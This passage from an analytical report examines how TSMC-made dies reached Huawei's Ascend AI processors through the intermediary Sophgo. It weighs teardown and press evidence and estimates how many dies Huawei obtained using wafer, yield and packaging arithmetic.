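The Kirin 9030 was harder to identify because it was the first known chip from its process. Before anyone had opened it, observers guessed that it used a 5-nanometre process, a 6-nanometre process or an improved N+2. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) assigned it to a new SMIC process that was denser than N+2 but much less dense than TSMC's and Samsung's 5-nanometre processes. In June 2026, Ahmad and Wagner published a teardown from SemiAnalysis's new laboratory in Oregon. They compared the Kirin with the Helio G99, a cheap MediaTek phone chip that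 TSMC had made on N6.

The two processes had the same gate pitch, 57 nanometres, and similar overall density. But the Kirin's M0 wires were 32.5 nanometres apart, against about 40 on the TSMC chip. SMIC also placed contacts directly above the working part of the transistor, which TSMC did not do on N6. The Kirin used a single type of logic cell, while TSMC offers both dense and fast cells on N6.

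These differences rule out N6, but it is the resemblance to N+2 that points to SMIC. Both SMIC processes have three M1 wires for every two gates and an M3 pitch of 44 nanometres. The two thick wiring layers at the top also have the same pitches in both, 1,920 and 4,600 nanometres. Designers have some freedom in the upper layers, so the match there is weaker evidence than the match lower down.

SemiAnalysis was launching a rival laboratory, so it had a commercial reason to catch TechInsights in a mistake, yet it reached the same conclusion about the Kirin 9030. This agreement also lends some support to TechInsights' attribution of the Ascend dies.

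Attributions to SMIC are slightly less certain than attributions to TSMC. TSMC presented its 7-nanometre process at conferences, and its customers openly named it as their manufacturer. SMIC had no public roadmap for N+3, as TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* notes, so laboratories had to identify both the process and its owner from the chips.

### What the silicon cannot show

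A cross-section identifies the process used to make a die, and more than one factory can run the same process. This makes little difference for TSMC, whose plants all belong to the same company. It may soon matter in China. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is licensing its N+2 and N+3 processes to another Chinese foundry group, Hua Hong, at the government's direction. A die that matches N+2 could then have come from either company, and an analyst could mistakenly count Hua Hong's dies toward SMIC's capacity.

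The date of manufacture is also hard to establish. TSMC began mass production on N7 in April 2018, so an N7 die in a commercial product was probably made after that, and it must have been made before the laboratory bought it. For a card bought in 2024, this leaves a range of about six years, with the 2020 ban in the middle. A date on the package gives only the latest possible date for the die. Ahmad and Wagner found memory in a Kirin 9030 phone with a code for week 45 of 2025, but that was when the memory was packaged, and the dies inside could have been in storage for some time. This is a particular problem for Huawei's Ascends, since Huawei apparently received bare dies and had them packaged in China.

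Nor do the dimensions reveal who ordered the die, which companies handled it on the way to Huawei, or how many others TSMC made.

### From a few opened chips to all of them

One TSMC die in an Ascend is enough to prove that TSMC made some of them. It says very little about the rest. Suppose that a share *p* of all Ascends contains dies from another foundry and that a laboratory picks *n* processors at random. The chance that it finds only TSMC dies is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95 per cent upper bound on *p* is the value at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

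*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With one processor the bound is 95 per cent, so nearly all the others could contain dies from elsewhere. The bound falls to 26 per cent with ten processors and 9.5 per cent with thirty. A laboratory would have to open 29 Ascends and find TSMC silicon in every one to show that at least nine in ten contain TSMC dies, and 59 to show that at least 19 in 20 do.

A much smaller sample can refute the opposite belief, held by many observers, that SMIC made nearly all the newer Ascends. If SMIC had made 90 per cent of them, the chance of finding TSMC dies in all of three randomly chosen processors would be one in a thousand. If it had made half, the chance of finding them in all of five would be about 3 per cent. A handful of random samples can therefore rule out that TSMC's dies were rare, though SMIC's exact share would remain very uncertain.

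The Apple A9 shows how easily a few samples can miss a second supplier. A developer's app identified the manufacturer of the A9 in more than 250,000 phones, and 63 per cent had Samsung's version. Opening three of those phones at random would have given a 30 per cent chance of finding processors from the same foundry in all three. A year later, TechInsights found a TSMC processor in its iPhone 7 but wrote that it did not know whether Apple was also using another source.

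Even 250,000 phones were not a random sample, because their owners had chosen to take part. AnandTech still thought the figure should be reasonably accurate, given the number of phones. Ascend samples are not random either, and they are much smaller. Huawei's large customers put most of these processors straight into data centres, so a foreign laboratory has to test what it can find for sale. Those cards may be older stock or come from a particular reseller. If Huawei sent SMIC's dies to certain customers or used them in certain products, a laboratory could buy many cards and never find one.

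Samples can also be related. If ten processors come from two servers, and Huawei filled each server from a single batch, the laboratory has only two independent observations. The upper bound is then 78 per cent, three times the bound for ten independent ones. The two computing dies in a 910C should not count as two samples either, because the assembler may well have taken both from the same wafer.

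Buying several units at different times reduces these risks. Ahmad and Wagner found memory from both Samsung and the Chinese company CXMT in the same model of Huawei phone, and TechInsights found memory from two suppliers in the 910Cs it examined. In either case, a laboratory that opened only one unit would have reported one supplier.

Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) claim in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* that every 910B and 910C that the US government, TechInsights and others had acquired contained TSMC dies. They do not say how many processors were acquired or how each laboratory identified the dies, and it is unclear whether they had seen all the results themselves.

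The claim is still good evidence that TSMC's dies were common in Ascends by April 2025. Several organisations had apparently looked, and if another foundry had made most of the dies, they should have found at least one of them unless their samples were badly skewed. TechInsights later found TSMC dies in several 910Cs, which fits with this.

It is much weaker evidence that SMIC's share was negligible, which Patel, Nishball and Xie did not claim. They wrote that TSMC had made "the vast majority" of the dies and that SMIC could also make the chip. If "vast majority" means at least nine in ten, the samples alone could support the claim only if there were at least 29, picked at random. The US government might have obtained that many, but nobody has said so. The claim is probably based partly on what SemiAnalysis knew about Huawei's orders, since they wrote in the same passage that Huawei had obtained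 about $500 million worth of wafers from TSMC through another company.

The claim may not hold for processors that Huawei sold after April 2025. As its stock of TSMC dies ran down, Huawei would have needed to get a larger share of its dies from SMIC to keep up production.

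## How did dies ordered by Sophgo end up in Huawei processors?

Nobody has published a record of how the dies got from TSMC to Huawei. Unnamed sources named Sophgo as the buyer in October 2024, and the US government blacklisted the company three months later. The rest of the route is largely inferred.

### Who is Sophgo?

Sophgo spun off in 2020 from Bitmain, which makes cryptocurrency-mining machines, according to Clarke, in *TSMC cuts off Bitmain-related AI developer after Huawei find*. Micree Zhan co-founded both companies. Sophgo designs AI processors and chips based on RISC-V, an open-source processor architecture, and lists more than ten research sites in China. Che (2025), in *TSMC cuts ties with Singapore firm over chip found in Huawei processor*, describes it as an active company with a large office in a Beijing technology park.

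Sophgo's links with Bitmain continued after the spin-off. In 2023 Sophgo wrote to the US Federal Communications Commission from a Bitmain email address, according to a Reuters story in the Taipei Times. Prosecutors in Taiwan had raided Bitmain's operations there in 2021 and accused two affiliates of illegally recruiting semiconductor engineers. Four defendants pleaded guilty and paid fines. The case had no reported connection with Huawei.

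In the AFP story that Fortune published, Taiwan's economic ministry had described the customer that TSMC cut off as "an old client" from before the September 2020 deadline. That description fits Sophgo only if the company signed with TSMC within months of its founding, or if the ministry was counting earlier dealings with Bitmain.

### What did Sophgo deny?

Sophgo said it had "never been engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei", according to the South China Morning Post's *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025). It pointed to the investigation report it had sent TSMC and said it obeyed all applicable laws, including US export controls. Sophgo also said the Commerce Department's investigation did not relate to the company, according to Data Center Dynamics.

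Sophgo's denial is broader than those of TSMC and Huawei because the word "indirect" also rules out a sale through a third company, at least one that Sophgo knew about. The denial could still be true if Sophgo sold the dies to a buyer who hid their destination, or if someone used its TSMC account without its managers' knowledge. But none of the press reports quotes Sophgo denying that it ordered a matching die.

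If Sophgo had ordered the dies for its own products, it could have shown TSMC the products or the unused dies. Its report may have included such evidence, but the contents are not public, and there is no sign that TSMC resumed shipments after receiving the report. No public proceeding has tested Sophgo's account.

### How strong is the evidence for each step?

| Step | Main public evidence | Strength |
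|---|---|---|
| TSMC made the dies | Teardowns and TSMC's 2025 statement | Very strong |
| Sophgo ordered them | Unnamed sources, TSMC's halt in shipments, US government actions | Fairly strong, but no order document is public |
| Huawei received them | The dies are inside Huawei processors | Certain for the opened processors, inferred for the rest |
| The route from TSMC to Huawei | Unnamed industry sources and the blacklisting of a packaging company | Weak |

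The first reports that Sophgo had ordered the dies came in October 2024, when Reuters cited two people and The Information named the company on the same day. In April 2025, two people told Reuters, in a story carried by Claims Journal, that the Commerce Department had been investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo. They may have been the same two people as in October, so the second story may not be independent confirmation.

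The US government's public statements support the claim but do not make it outright. In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025) added Sophgo, several related companies and two others to the blacklist. The Bureau wrote that they "pose a risk of diversion to Huawei", not that they had diverted anything. To list a company, it needs only "reasonable cause to believe" that the company is, or may become, a threat. In a press release, the Bureau accused Sophgo of acting "at the behest of Beijing" to advance Chinese chip production, but that accusation does not explain how any dies reached Huawei.

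A letter from the House Select Committee on China (2026) is much more direct. John Moolenaar, the committee's chairman, wrote that Sophgo had ordered the wafers as if they were for its own products and then diverted them to Huawei. But he cited a SemiAnalysis article for this, so the letter adds little independent evidence. The letter also dates TechInsights' discovery of the 910C's dies to October 2024, a year too early.

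The teardowns prove that Huawei received some of the dies, but not that it received all of them. Sophgo could have kept some or sold some to other buyers. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters only that the dies matching Sophgo's design "likely" ended up with Huawei.

TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) summarises the most specific account of the route, from industry sources quoted by the Taiwanese outlet TechNews. The sources said that a third party orders the silicon and ships it to China, where other companies cut it up and package it into AI processors. This fits TechInsights' suspicion that the packaging was Chinese. But the sources were describing a general practice and gave no shipping dates, addresses or names of carriers.

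One possible packager is Quliang Electronics, a company in China's Fujian province that the Bureau blacklisted in the same rule as Sophgo. In a January 2022 Nikkei Asia article, *Huawei bets big on chip packaging to counter U.S. clampdown*, four people said Quliang was expanding to put Huawei's advanced packaging designs into production and to test Huawei's chip-stacking techniques. At least three of the companies listed alongside Sophgo also had addresses in Fujian.

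Quliang therefore had the right customer and roughly the right skills, and the US government evidently saw some connection. But the Bureau gave the same reason for listing all 16 companies and did not say what each had done. No public evidence shows that a TSMC die entered Quliang's factory.

### Front company, shell company or intermediary?

Moolenaar calls Sophgo a "front company", meaning one that orders in its own name for a hidden buyer, which implies that Sophgo knew from the start who the dies were for. TrendForce and the Tom's Hardware article *TSMC halts Ascend 910B shipments* use "proxy" in much the same sense, though both also report Sophgo's denial.

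CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* alleged in 2025 that Huawei had used "shell companies" to get access to TSMC, according to Fortune (2025). In a passage quoted by Tom's Hardware, CSIS attributes its information about the dies to conversations with government officials. Shell companies have little or no business of their own, so the term does not describe Sophgo. The plural may mean that CSIS also had other companies in mind.

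Bloomberg's 2025 report on the 910C called Sophgo an "intermediary", a more neutral word that means only that the dies passed through it. But the report also stated that Sophgo had not disclosed that it would resell the dies to Huawei, which is almost as strong a claim as Moolenaar's.

The public evidence best supports calling Sophgo an "intermediary." "Front company" may well be accurate, but nobody has published evidence of what Sophgo knew when it placed the order. The distinction also affects how a foundry could catch such an order, because checking whether a customer has engineers and products would expose a shell company but not a working chip designer ordering for someone else.

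### How can investigators trace an order?

Investigators can trace the dies from the finished processor, as a laboratory does, or from the purchase, using the foundry's files, the customer's accounts, company registers and trade data.

A foundry needs the designer's layout to make the masks that print each layer of a chip, so TSMC had its customers' layouts on file. It could compare these with TechInsights' images of the die to find which customer had supplied the matching layout. This is presumably how it linked the die to a customer by 11 October 2024.

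TSMC's comparison of the layouts is potentially the best evidence that Sophgo ordered the die, but outsiders know only that the layouts "matched", according to Reuters' sources. Layouts identical down to the smallest shapes would rule out coincidence, while a general resemblance would be weaker evidence. Even an identical layout would not prove that Sophgo was the only buyer, because Huawei could have given the same files to more than one company.

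Investigators can compare a customer's orders with what it is known to sell. SemiAnalysis put Sophgo's wafer orders at $500 million. To use those wafers in its own AI processors, Sophgo would also have needed memory, packaging and buyers on a similar scale, yet Tom's Hardware's *TSMC ends contract with Singapore-based company over alleged Huawei ties* called it "a relatively unknown entity".

A large order from Sophgo could have had an innocent explanation. Chip designers have to order well before they sell anything, and Sophgo was affiliated with Bitmain, an established buyer of chips. In August 2024, the Taiwanese research institute DSET reported that Bitmain aimed to challenge Nvidia and AMD in AI chips. TSMC would have needed to ask for evidence of customers and packaging contracts to tell an ambitious newcomer from a company buying for someone else.

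According to Chinese records cited by TrendForce, Sophgo's legal representative, Zhao Hong'ai, owned about 30 per cent of the company. Zhan still owned more than 20 per cent through several layers of shareholders. Sophgo's ownership therefore links it to Bitmain rather than Huawei. TrendForce also reports that Bitmain had early ties with Huawei and hired former Huawei employees as executives when Sophgo started. This is weak evidence of a link to Huawei, since Huawei has many former employees and Chinese chip firms have good reason to hire them.

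Ownership checks work best when the hidden buyer holds shares in the company placing the order. Huawei did not need shares in Sophgo if it could pay for the dies. Sophgo's many related companies would also have made payments harder to trace. Several of them appear on the Entity List under more than one name, including Suanneng, Suanfeng and Sophon.

An unexplained jump in a company's sales can reveal a hidden trade. Patel and colleagues accused CoAsia Electronics and Faraday of supplying China with non-functional chips that carried high-bandwidth memory. They believed the trade had stopped, and noted that revenue had returned to normal. This method needs published accounts, but Sophgo was not listed when it reportedly placed the orders.

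An outsider would not have spotted the orders in TSMC's accounts. Che cites a survey in which analysts expected TSMC to earn $10.4 billion from mainland China in 2024, 26 per cent more than the year before. That implies about $18.7 billion over 2023 and 2024, the years in which Moolenaar places the orders. The $500 million would be less than 3 per cent of this, far too little to stand out. Customs statistics are little help because they group many kinds of chips together. The shipping papers for individual consignments would be far more useful, but nobody has published them.

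### Could such a complex design get past TSMC?

Tom's Hardware was referring to the entire package, including an input/output die and four memory stacks, when it called this impossible. But a customer ordering bare silicon would have had to show TSMC only the computing die. TrendForce similarly argues that buying the parts separately and joining them in China makes it easier to use a proxy.

Sophgo designed AI processors, so it was a plausible customer for an AI die. A foundry's routine layout checks are largely automated and test whether its process can make the design. They don't identify who will use it.

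TSMC has acknowledged that it made the die, which settles whether this could happen. But Tom's Hardware was right that a foundry sees much of what it manufactures. The layout would have shown a very large die with rows of repeated computing cores and connections for high-bandwidth memory, features that together point strongly to an AI processor for data centres.

US rules barred TSMC from making certain advanced chips for any Chinese customer without a licence, and Heim told Reuters that Sophgo's design was for AI. In his view, the type of chip and the location of the customer's headquarters should have been enough to stop TSMC, even if it did not suspect Huawei's involvement.

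Moolenaar puts more of the blame on customers, who he says could "simply lie" to a foundry about a chip's specifications and its final user. A customer could certainly lie about the final user, and perhaps about how fast the chip would run. It would be much harder to lie about the number of cores, because TSMC had the layout. It is not publicly known whether TSMC's staff overlooked these features or saw them and accepted Sophgo's explanation.

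The packaging was another possible warning sign, because someone would have to join the die to memory. TSMC could have asked who would do that and where to send the silicon. According to The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026), TSMC's guidance now calls for closer scrutiny of parent companies, major shareholders, packaging providers and shipping routes, including for orders placed through foreign intermediaries.

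In Sophgo's case, TSMC would probably have found it more useful to ask about the packager than about shareholders. If Sophgo had named Quliang, a quick search would have turned up the Nikkei Asia article linking that company to Huawei. Sophgo could have named a different packager, but TSMC could then have asked that company to confirm the order.

### Were there other orders?

Three people told Che in January 2025 that TSMC had also cut ties with PowerAIR, a small company in Singapore. TSMC had reviewed its customers after its die was found in the 910B, and the review raised the possibility of another export-control violation. The US blacklisted PowerAIR and Sophgo in the same rule, less than a week after Che's article appeared.

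PowerAIR looks much more like a shell company than Sophgo does. According to Singapore's business register, it was registered only in September 2023 and works mainly in engineering design and consultancy. Che found no website, telephone number or email address for it. DIGITIMES reported that TSMC's investigation found PowerAIR lacked engineering resources and partnerships with established chip designers.

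There is good evidence that TSMC found PowerAIR suspicious, but PowerAIR's link to Huawei seems to be a presumption. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC could not find out who would use PowerAIR's chips and so assumed a possible connection with Huawei. No source says what PowerAIR ordered, how much it received or whether any of its chips turned up in a Huawei product. PowerAIR also cannot be the "old client" that TSMC cut off in October 2024, because it was barely a year old.

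In September 2025, Patel and colleagues said they believed TSMC had also made the Kunpeng 930, Huawei's new server processor, on a 5-nanometre process. If so, Huawei had got a more advanced design than the Ascend past TSMC's checks.

Some physical evidence supports the part about TSMC. According to Wccftech, Kurnalsalts, who also published photographs of the Ascend dies, took apart a Kunpeng 930 and found four computing dies of about 252 square millimetres each and a larger input/output die. Zafar wrote in *Huawei’s Latest Datacenter Chip Continues To Use 5 Year Old Technology* that the memory on the computing dies appeared to come from TSMC's N5 process. DIGITIMES's *Huawei data center chip stuck on outdated 5nm node, teardown reveals* said only that the chip "may" rely on that process.

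TrendForce's *Huawei’s 5nm Kunpeng 930 Leak Raises Big Question* (2025) cites other reports that suggested SMIC had made the computing dies on its N+3 process. This seems less likely, partly because the Kirin 9030, the first chip that laboratories assigned to N+3, came out after this teardown. A careful measurement should also be able to distinguish the two processes, since TSMC's densest N5 memory cell measures 0.021 square micrometres, about a fifth less than the 0.026 that Ahmad and Wagner estimated for N+3. Still, the evidence for TSMC comes from one person's analysis, and no established laboratory has publicly confirmed it.

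If TSMC made the dies, it may have done so legally. Ahmad and Wagner note that Huawei was one of the first customers for TSMC's N5 process, alongside Apple, and remained a customer until late 2020. Huawei is known to have stored chips from that period. The processor in its Qingyun L540 laptop was packaged in week 35 of 2020, about two weeks before the deadline for shipments, according to TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop*.

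The Kunpeng 930's support for DDR5 memory, whose standard dates from July 2020, does not prove that its computing dies are newer than the ban. The memory connections are probably on the input/output die, which SMIC reportedly made and which Huawei could have added later. TSMC cut off a customer over the Ascend, but nobody has reported that it did so over the Kunpeng, so an illegal order is possible but far from established.

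The claim about network switches is even weaker. Patel and colleagues believed that Huawei was using shell companies to have TSMC make the switches that connect the processors in its CloudMatrix 384 system, and was stockpiling them. They did not name any of the companies or cite a teardown of a switch. In April 2025, SemiAnalysis had also mentioned a rumour that Huawei was still receiving TSMC wafers. TSMC later said that the 910C contained the old die, which is evidence against a new source of Ascend dies, but its statement did not cover switches or server processors.

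If Patel and colleagues are right, estimates of China's AI chip output have another problem. Every switch or server processor that TSMC makes leaves SMIC with more wafers for Ascends, so TSMC could be increasing the number of Ascends that Huawei can build even if none of the new ones contain a TSMC die.

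## How many TSMC dies did Huawei obtain?

Public estimates range from just over 2 million to just under 3 million dies. TSMC must know how many wafers it shipped to Sophgo, but neither it nor the US government has published a count. The three original estimates all date from the spring of 2025.

CSIS published the first estimate on 7 March, in a report by Gregory Allen, director of its AI centre. Unnamed government officials had told CSIS that TSMC made more than 2 million computing dies for the 910B and that Huawei now had all of them. Allen qualified their claim with the words "if true". On 8 April, Lennart Heim of RAND told Reuters, in a story carried by Claims Journal, that TSMC had made nearly three million dies matching Sophgo's design. On 16 April, Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis put the number at 2.9 million.

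| Source | Date | Dies | Basis given |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | 7 March 2025 | more than 2 million | unnamed government officials |
| Heim | 8 April 2025 | nearly 3 million | none in the Reuters story |
| Patel and colleagues | 16 April 2025 | 2.9 million | the same article puts the wafers at about $500 million |

The estimates are technically consistent, since 2.9 million is "more than 2 million", but an official who had seen a count of 2.9 million would probably have said "nearly 3 million". The officials either had an earlier, incomplete count in March or were counting something slightly different.

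### Does $500 million buy 2.9 million dies?

The first step is to work out how many dies fit on a wafer. A common approximation is:

dies per wafer = π(*d*/2)² / *S* − π*d* / √(2*S*)

Here *d* is the wafer's diameter and *S* is the area of one die. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, which gives 106 for a 300 mm wafer and a die of 665.6 square millimetres. Rectangular dies can't fill a circular wafer, so some silicon around the rim is wasted. The second term estimates this loss as 26 dies by dividing the wafer's circumference by the diagonal of a square die of the same area. That leaves 80 dies, the number CSIS uses. The true number could differ by a few, depending on the die's proportions and how close to the edge TSMC can print.

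If $500 million bought 2.9 million good dies, each cost about $172. A wafer on which all 80 dies worked would have cost $13,800. That is the upper limit on the wafer price, because at a higher price $500 million could not have bought 2.9 million good dies even with perfect yield. With a yield of 70 per cent, a wafer has 56 good dies, so the implied price is about $9,700 per wafer and Huawei would have needed about 52,000 wafers.

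Yields for other chips made on TSMC's 7-nanometre process help test whether 70 per cent is reasonable. CSIS reports that about 41.5 per cent of Nvidia's dies had no defects when the company moved to that process in 2020. Nvidia's main AI die of that generation, the A100, measures 826 square millimetres. In a simple model where yield is *e*^(−*AD*), with *A* the die area and *D* the defect density, this implies a density of about 0.106 defects per square centimetre. At that density, Apple's much smaller A12 would have a yield of just over 91 per cent. CSIS puts it at more than 90 per cent, so the model seems to work well enough here.

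For the Ascend die, the model predicts that 49 per cent would have no defects. Many of the others would still be usable, because Huawei can switch off a faulty core. If the cores take up half the die, only defects in the other half would ruin it, and the usable yield would rise to 70 per cent. The one-half figure is a guess, but TSMC had had several more years to reduce its defect rate by the time it made most of these dies, so 70 per cent is plausible and may be too low.

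The price is harder to check because TSMC does not publish its N7 wafer prices, and a small design firm would probably pay more than Apple. The next table shows how many good dies $500 million would buy at various prices and yields.

| Price per wafer | 50% yield | 70% yield | 90% yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8,000 | 2.5 million | 3.5 million | 4.5 million |
| $10,000 | 2.0 million | 2.8 million | 3.6 million |
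| $12,000 | 1.7 million | 2.3 million | 3.0 million |
| $14,000 | 1.4 million | 2.0 million | 2.6 million |

The bill and the die count that Patel and colleagues give are consistent with each other at ordinary wafer prices and yields. But the same bill is also consistent with 2 million dies, at $10,000 per wafer and a yield of 50 per cent or at $14,000 and 70 per cent. Even knowing the bill to within a few per cent would not be enough to choose between the estimates without also knowing the wafer price and yield.

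The estimates may even describe the same order. About 52,000 wafers carry 4.1 million dies. With the yields above, 2.9 million would be usable, including 2.0 million with no defects. Both estimates would be right if the officials counted only perfect dies and Patel and colleagues counted every die Huawei could sell. This is speculation, since no source explains what it counted as a die. CSIS suspects that a similar confusion between perfect and usable dies led to conflicting reports of SMIC's yield.

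### From dies to processors

Patel and colleagues wrote that the 2.9 million dies were enough for 800,000 910Bs and 1.05 million 910Cs. A 910B needs one die and a 910C needs two, so these processors would use all 2.9 million. The calculation doesn't allow for losses in assembly, so Huawei must have made fewer processors with that mix.

Press coverage of the CSIS report produced a lower figure for the 910C by starting from fewer dies and allowing for packaging losses. Two million dies could make 1 million 910Cs, but industry sources told CSIS that only about 75 per cent survived packaging. That leaves 750,000, the number in the headline of Zafar's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. Zafar credited the figure to CSIS, which supplied the die count and the survival rate but never did the calculation. CSIS went on to write that Huawei had enough dies for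 a million 910Cs.

With the same allowance, about 790,000 of the 1.05 million 910Cs in the SemiAnalysis figure would survive. A larger share of 910Bs should survive, because the 910B usually has half as many computing dies and memory stacks. If each part fails independently, that share is the square root of 0.75, or 87 per cent, which leaves about 690,000. The total then falls from 1.85 million processors to 1.48 million.

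| | From 2 million dies | From 2.9 million dies |
|---|---|---|
| All 910Bs, no losses | 2 million | 2.9 million |
| All 910Bs, 87% survive | 1.7 million | 2.5 million |
| All 910Cs, no losses | 1 million | 1.45 million |
| All 910Cs, 75% survive | 750,000 | 1.1 million |

Published counts of processors depend on whether the author assumed the 910B or the 910C. Assuming the 910B gives at least twice as many processors, while the two estimates of the die count differ by only 45 per cent. The choice hardly affects total computing power, since a 910C has about twice the power of a top-model 910B. The number of dies is therefore a better guide to what Huawei gained than the number of processors.

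Tom's Hardware objected in March 2025 that the 910C has only one computing die, which would double the number of 910Cs that could be made from the same dies. The paper on the CloudMatrix 384 system contradicts this. Tom's Hardware also claimed that the dies TSMC made in 2023 and 2024 were for the original Ascend 910, whose dies are smaller (the formula gives 124 per wafer), but the teardowns contradict that claim.

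Shipments offer another rough check. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues put them at 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and projected 805,000 for 2025, of which 653,000 would be 910Cs. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate of about 50,000 910Cs for 2024. These shipments would require about 2.0 million dies without losses, or 2.6 million with the losses above. Patel and colleagues expected the stock of TSMC dies to last into 2026, which is consistent with a starting figure of 2.9 million. However, some of the dies in those processors came from SMIC. The check also uses SemiAnalysis's numbers on both sides, so it shows that the firm has been consistent but is little evidence that its count is right.

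### Are there really three estimates?

The three sources may not have counted separately, so their figures may be weaker evidence than three independent counts would be. CSIS thanks Heim for commenting on drafts of its report, so he had probably seen the officials' figure a month before he gave Reuters his own. His figure was higher, so he presumably had further information, but the Reuters story doesn't indicate what it was. The figure from Patel and colleagues appeared eight days after Heim's and is nearly identical. One could have come from the other, or both from the same person.

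The $500 million figure may not be independent evidence. Reuters' sources said that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more, under rules that allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. Patel and colleagues mention the fine immediately after the value of the wafers and point out that the fine is twice that value. They may have learned the value from someone who knew about the orders, or they may have halved Reuters' $1 billion.

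If Patel and colleagues got the $500 million by halving the $1 billion fine, it should be treated as a minimum. A $1 billion fine is legal only if the transactions were worth at least $500 million, and the sources said the fine could be $1 billion "or more". At $10,000 a wafer and a 70 per cent yield, every additional $100 million in sales would add 560,000 dies. Patel and colleagues were also careless about the penalty. They wrote that TSMC "is being fined" when no fine had been announced, and that it had "profited" by $500 million, although the limit on the fine depends on the value of the sales.

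All the estimates could ultimately come from TSMC. The company notified the Commerce Department in October 2024 and has said it is cooperating with the investigation, so US officials may well have seen its shipment figures. In that case, the three estimates would be a single estimate rounded differently. It would be a good estimate of how many wafers TSMC sold, since nobody is better placed to know that. The claim that all the dies reached Huawei would be less certain, because TSMC's records end with the delivery to its customer.

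The public evidence therefore supports a number in the low millions fairly well. The evidence for choosing between 2 million and 3 million is much weaker than the closeness of the two newer figures might suggest. The higher figure is more recent and fits the reported value of the orders at reasonable prices, which is a modest reason to prefer it.

### How the numbers changed as others repeated them

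Dozens of later articles and policy papers give a figure for the dies, which can make the evidence look much broader than it is. Those that name a source tend to rely, directly or indirectly, on CSIS, Heim's remark or SemiAnalysis, and several give a figure that differs from the original.

CSIS wrote that Huawei had obtained "more than 2 million" dies. Within days, Tom's Hardware reported "as many as two million", which turned a minimum into a maximum. A later CSIS paper, *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, gives "2 million" with neither qualifier. Neither that paper nor Allen's congressional testimony, CSIS's *DeepSeek*, should count as a second source, because the paper comes from the same think tank and Allen explained that many of his remarks reflected the March report.

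*The H20 Problem*, an April 2025 paper from the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, gives two different counts. In one place it says Huawei bought "over two million" dies, citing both CSIS and Reuters. Its summary says TSMC made "over three million" for Chinese firms, but the footnote cites only the Reuters story, in which Heim said "nearly" three million. The summary's wording could include Chinese customers other than Huawei, but the Reuters story gives no count for any of them.

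SamMobile (2025) gave the figure in chips rather than dies, reporting that Huawei had secured enough TSMC dies to make nearly three million Ascend chips. That would be possible only if every die had gone into a 910B and none had failed in assembly. The article was about the 910C, and the same dies could make at most 1.45 million of those. It also reported that TSMC had been fined $1 billion.

Asia Business Daily's *Chinese Huawei Secures 2 Million TSMC AI Chips Through Paper Company* attributed the CSIS count to "Taiwanese officials", but CSIS wrote only "government officials". CSIS's previous sentence quotes a Taiwanese official who had told the New York Times that the chips ended up with Huawei, and Asia Business Daily seems to have merged the two attributions. The difference matters because a Taiwanese official might have got the number directly from TSMC, while an American one might have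 got it from the Commerce Department's investigation.

The most official-looking source is Moolenaar's August 2026 letter for the House Select Committee on China, which gives figures of "millions" of dies and roughly $500 million of wafers. For both figures he cited only the April 2025 article in the SemiAnalysis newsletter, although he was writing to the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the department that was investigating TSMC. He may have known an official figure that he could not publish, but the letter suggests that no new public evidence on the number had appeared in the sixteen months since the article.

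### Which records would settle it?

TSMC's shipping records are the obvious place to start. A foundry has to track which design is on each wafer, so TSMC could state how many wafers it made with the layout that matched the Ascend die and when each batch left the factory. Multiplying the number of wafers by the number of dies on each, which TSMC would also know, would give the total printed. To find out how many worked, an investigator would also need the results of wafer testing, in which probes check each die electrically before the wafer is cut. TSMC would have those results if it did the testing. If Sophgo took the wafers untested, a company in China has the test results.

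The US government could release part of this information without publishing TSMC's files. According to the Reuters story, the Commerce Department typically begins a case by sending the company a "proposed charging letter", which usually gives the dates of the alleged violations, their value and the formula for the penalty. Such a letter would replace the $500 million figure with an official one and show whether the orders began in 2023 or earlier.

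Settlements in other Huawei cases have made such values public. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million over shipments to Huawei worth more than $1.1 billion. *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in 'illicit' sales* (Morales, 2026) reported that the German company Bosch settled in June 2026 over goods and software it sold to Huawei between 2020 and 2024.

These cases also show that the value of the wafers could not be worked out from the size of a penalty alone. Bosch paid half the value of its sales and Seagate about 27 per cent, while the legal maximum is 200 per cent. A $1 billion settlement with TSMC could therefore correspond to $500 million of wafers at the maximum rate, $2 billion at Bosch's rate or $3.7 billion at Seagate's. A settlement would help only if it stated the value of the sales and separated the Ascend wafers from anything else that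 TSMC made for Sophgo. In August 2026 Moolenaar still called the penalty "potential".

Converting even a stated value into a number of wafers would require the wafer price, which TSMC has good commercial reasons to keep secret. A wafer count would be far more useful. If TSMC had shipped 52,000 wafers, the number of printed dies would be 4.1 million to within a few per cent, and only the yield would remain uncertain.

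Chinese companies' records would contain details missing from TSMC's. The packager would know how many dies it received, how many it used in 910Bs and 910Cs, and how many it ruined. Sophgo's accounts would show whether it kept or resold any. Neither company has an obvious reason to publish these records, and a US investigator has little power to demand them.

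## How far wrong can an estimate based on Chinese fab capacity go?

Huawei does not publish how many Ascends it makes, so analysts often estimate the number from the capacity of Chinese fabs. They start with wafers and work forward to finished processors:

processors per month = *W* × *a* × *D* × *y* × *p* / *n*

Here *W* is the number of wafers the fabs can process each month, *a* is the share of those wafers given to Ascend dies, *D* is the number of dies on a wafer, *y* is the share of dies that work, *p* is the share of processors that survive assembly, and *n* is the number of computing dies in each processor.

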